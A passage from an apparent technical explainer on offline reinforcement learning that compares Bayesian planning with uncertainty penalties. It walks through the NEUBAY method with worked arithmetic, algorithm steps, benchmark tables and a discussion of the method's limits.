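0.9 × (20q + 8.1 × (1 − q)) = 7.29 + 10.71q

This exceeds 10 when q is above 0.253. At q = 0.4 the plan is worth 11.57, although the average value of trying forever is 8 and a planner with that default would stay in S.

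No single default reproduces this plan. A default above 11.11 would send the planner to T, but a fixed policy would then keep trying after the reward turned out to be 0. Formally, the true model is a hidden part of the state that stays the same throughout an episode, and each reward gives information about it. The Bayesian policy therefore depends on the whole history, which makes it much harder to compute because the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

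Penalties for uncertainty lie between the worst case and the average. Ni and colleagues relate them to a softer kind of robust planning, in which the adversary may change the next-state probabilities but pays for moving away from the estimated ones. For one common measure of that distance, the next state is worth

−α × ln(average of e^(−value/α))

where α is the price. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 20 with equal probability. At α = 50 the formula gives 9.0, close to the average of 10, and at α = 5 it gives 3.4. At a very low price it approaches the worst case, 0. When α is large, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2α, which has the same form as a reward penalty.

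### NEUBAY, a planner without a penalty

Ni and colleagues presented NEUBAY, a Bayesian planner for offline data, at ICML 2026. Their motivating example is the pair of slot machines described earlier, where the data cover only the first machine and a large enough penalty always keeps the agent on it. Their agent had no penalty. Once deployed, it briefly tried the second machine, then stayed with whichever machine seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the second machine was worse, and much more when the second machine was better.

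Simple arithmetic explains the asymmetry. Each test lasted 100 pulls, and the first machine pays 0.5 per pull on average, so using it throughout would earn about 50. Suppose ten pulls are enough to judge the second machine. If it pays 0.2 on average, the agent switches back after ten pulls and loses 10 × 0.3 = 3. If it pays 0.8, the agent keeps using it and gains up to 100 × 0.3 = 30.

For larger problems, NEUBAY works as follows.

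1. Train 100 neural networks on the data and treat each as an equally likely model.
2. Pick one network at random, and a recorded state together with the history that led to it.
3. Simulate a run from there with the same network throughout, so that the policy can learn from the results which model it is in.
4. Stop when the networks disagree about a pair more than they do about any pair in the data, or when the episode ends.
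5. Train a policy with a memory on a mixture of real and simulated runs.

The policy's weights don't change after training. It adapts during an episode only through its memory.

Removing the penalty brings back overrated actions. NEUBAY counters them with long simulated runs. As in the edge-of-reach problem, the Q-value at the end of a run may be an untrained guess. After H steps the planner multiplies that guess by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the guess is 100 too high, the resulting error in the value at the start of the run is 95 for a 5-step run, 53 for 64 steps and 0.6 for 512.

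Longer runs also accumulate more backup error, which the paper's bound includes as a discounted sum. If each error is at most 0.1, the discounted sum is at most 0.5 for 5 steps and 9.9 for 512. The total bound is still much lower for the long run, at about 10.5 against 95.6, but it compares values within the model and leaves out the model's own errors. To limit those errors, Ni and colleagues normalise the networks' internal values, which restricts how far a predicted state can move in one step. In one test without this normalisation, the predictions became unstable after about ten steps.

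In 21 of the 23 tasks that allowed 1,000 steps, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset. Stopping earlier led to very poor results. The table gives average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Stop when disagreement exceeds | 12 D4RL walking and running datasets | 9 NeoRL walking and running datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
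| The level of 99.9% of the data | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The level of 99% of the data | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| The level of 90% of the data | 22.5 | 16.7 |

With the strictest limit, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the estimated Q-values were far above the returns the policies earned.

### Where conservative methods did better

NEUBAY achieved the best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It did not lead any benchmark overall. For the robot hand and the maze, the table compares NEUBAY with the best method that also learns a model.

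| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's performance varied widely with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. This fits the slot-machine example. When the recorded behaviour is bad, a planner can gain a lot by departing from it. With a narrow dataset from a decent policy, there is less to gain and the model has to extrapolate more.

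Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the 12 D4RL datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the two largest reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4. Scores on individual datasets changed a lot in both directions. On one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but three datasets that gained a lot each needed a different penalty size. In the maze, only four tasks had any success, and even the smallest penalty cut their average from 43.2 to 5.0. Since other conservative methods do much better in the maze, the missing penalty can't explain NEUBAY's weakness there.

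The scores are also imperfect evidence for the Bayesian part of the method, because memory helped in some tasks but not all. A version without memory, which can't adapt during an episode, scored 66.8 on NeoRL, slightly above the full version. It scored 75.8 on D4RL but fell to 1.3 in the maze. The researchers also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They say this is common for these benchmarks, but someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do it.

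They prove that the Bayesian policy beats the robust one by a definite margin for some problems and datasets. The proof constructs such a case, so it doesn't show how often one would occur in practice.

### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to Bayesian planning is that data on other pairs can't supply q. With no record of "try", the probability comes from someone's prior belief or from how a neural network happens to extrapolate. In the version where the agent can leave T, the agent stays in S if its engineer believes q is 0.2 and leaves S if the engineer believes it is 0.3, and both beliefs are consistent with every record. A sensitivity test also helps here. If all the plausible values of q lie between 0.3 and 0.9, the plan is the same for all of them, so nobody has to agree on a number.

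The prior is harder to inspect with networks. If all 100 networks extrapolate in the same wrong way, the planner treats their shared mistake as nearly certain. Adding networks doesn't supply the missing information, although increasing the number from five to 100 raised scores on the D4RL datasets from 65.9 to 80.1. Ni and colleagues suggest that limits in modelling this distribution may explain the weak results on narrow data, and name better uncertainty estimates as future work.

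NEUBAY's stopping rule also reintroduces an ordinary default, the Q-network's estimate of everything after the simulated run stops. The run ends as soon as the policy takes a pair on which the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. In the slot-machine example, where disagreement about the second machine was about ten times as high, the rule would end the run at the first pull of that machine. The slot-machine test didn't use the rule, so it shows Bayesian planning with less reliance on a default than the algorithm that produced the benchmark scores.

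A second objection is that a high average doesn't limit the worst outcome. In the irreversible version with q = 0.6, the Bayesian planner leaves S for an expected 10.8 and has a 40 percent chance of ending with nothing, while a robust planner keeps a guaranteed 10. Learning while acting doesn't help if the first trial does the damage. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and say that penalties can be added back where safety is critical. Those penalties would restore caution only about pairs on which the networks disagree.
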